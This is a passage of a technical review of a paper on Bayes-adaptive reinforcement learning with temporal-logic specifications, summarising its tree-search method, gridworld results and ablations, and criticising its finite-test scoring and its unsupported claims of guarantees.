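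*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) combines such a model with an automaton for an LTL formula. There are far too many possible beliefs for an exact solution, so the method uses tree search. Before each action, the planner samples many models from its belief and simulates possible continuations in them, favouring actions that have done well or that it has rarely tried. It tracks the automaton state in each simulation and ends the simulation as soon as the formula can no longer be satisfied. The planner gets a reward for reaching accepting automaton states and a smaller one for progress towards them.

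The table compares this method's results on a 10 × 10 grid where moves can slip with those of a method that learns action values directly, without a model.

| Task | Bayes-adaptive | Without a model | Training episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 99.3% | 98.1% | 200 and 200 |
| Reach two goals in order and avoid unsafe cells | 99.4% | 96.8% | 75 and 125 |
| Reach three goals in order | 99.8% | 99.5% | 75 and 125 |
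| Visit two goals again and again | 4.54 rounds | 3.94 rounds | 300 and 400 |

The method's main benefit is that it needs less training. Tracking the automaton state in the tree search and rewarding progress both proved essential. Without the tracking, success on the three-goal task was only 7.8 per cent after the same number of episodes. Without the rewards, it was 5.7 per cent, although training for 175 episodes raised it to a level similar to the full method's. The learned model can also make training safer. The planner replaced an action when the model predicted too high a risk of entering an unsafe cell at the next step, which reduced violations on the reach-avoid task from 21.5 to 18.7 over 40 episodes.

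For the repeated visits, the score is the average number of rounds completed in a finite test, which can rank policies in the wrong order. Suppose one policy completes four rounds in the time allowed and can continue forever. A faster policy has time for five, but enters a permanent trap with probability 0.01 in each round. The faster policy scores higher, with an average of 4.85 completed rounds, but its satisfaction probability is 0 and the slower policy's is 1. Another task, balancing a pole on a cart, requires the cart to visit a certain position infinitely often. The paper reports 100 per cent satisfaction for this task, which a finite test can't establish.

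Hau and Abate give no lower bound on the satisfaction probability of the policy their planner returns. They write that their reward function guarantees the highest satisfaction probability, but the planner looks only a limited number of steps ahead, discounts later rewards and runs finitely many simulations. A user could freeze the final policy and check it on models sampled from the posterior. On the grid, this would give a credible bound that depends on the Dirichlet prior. For the cart, the belief consists of weights on a fixed collection of neural networks, so a fault that none of them can predict has zero posterior probability, whatever the data.
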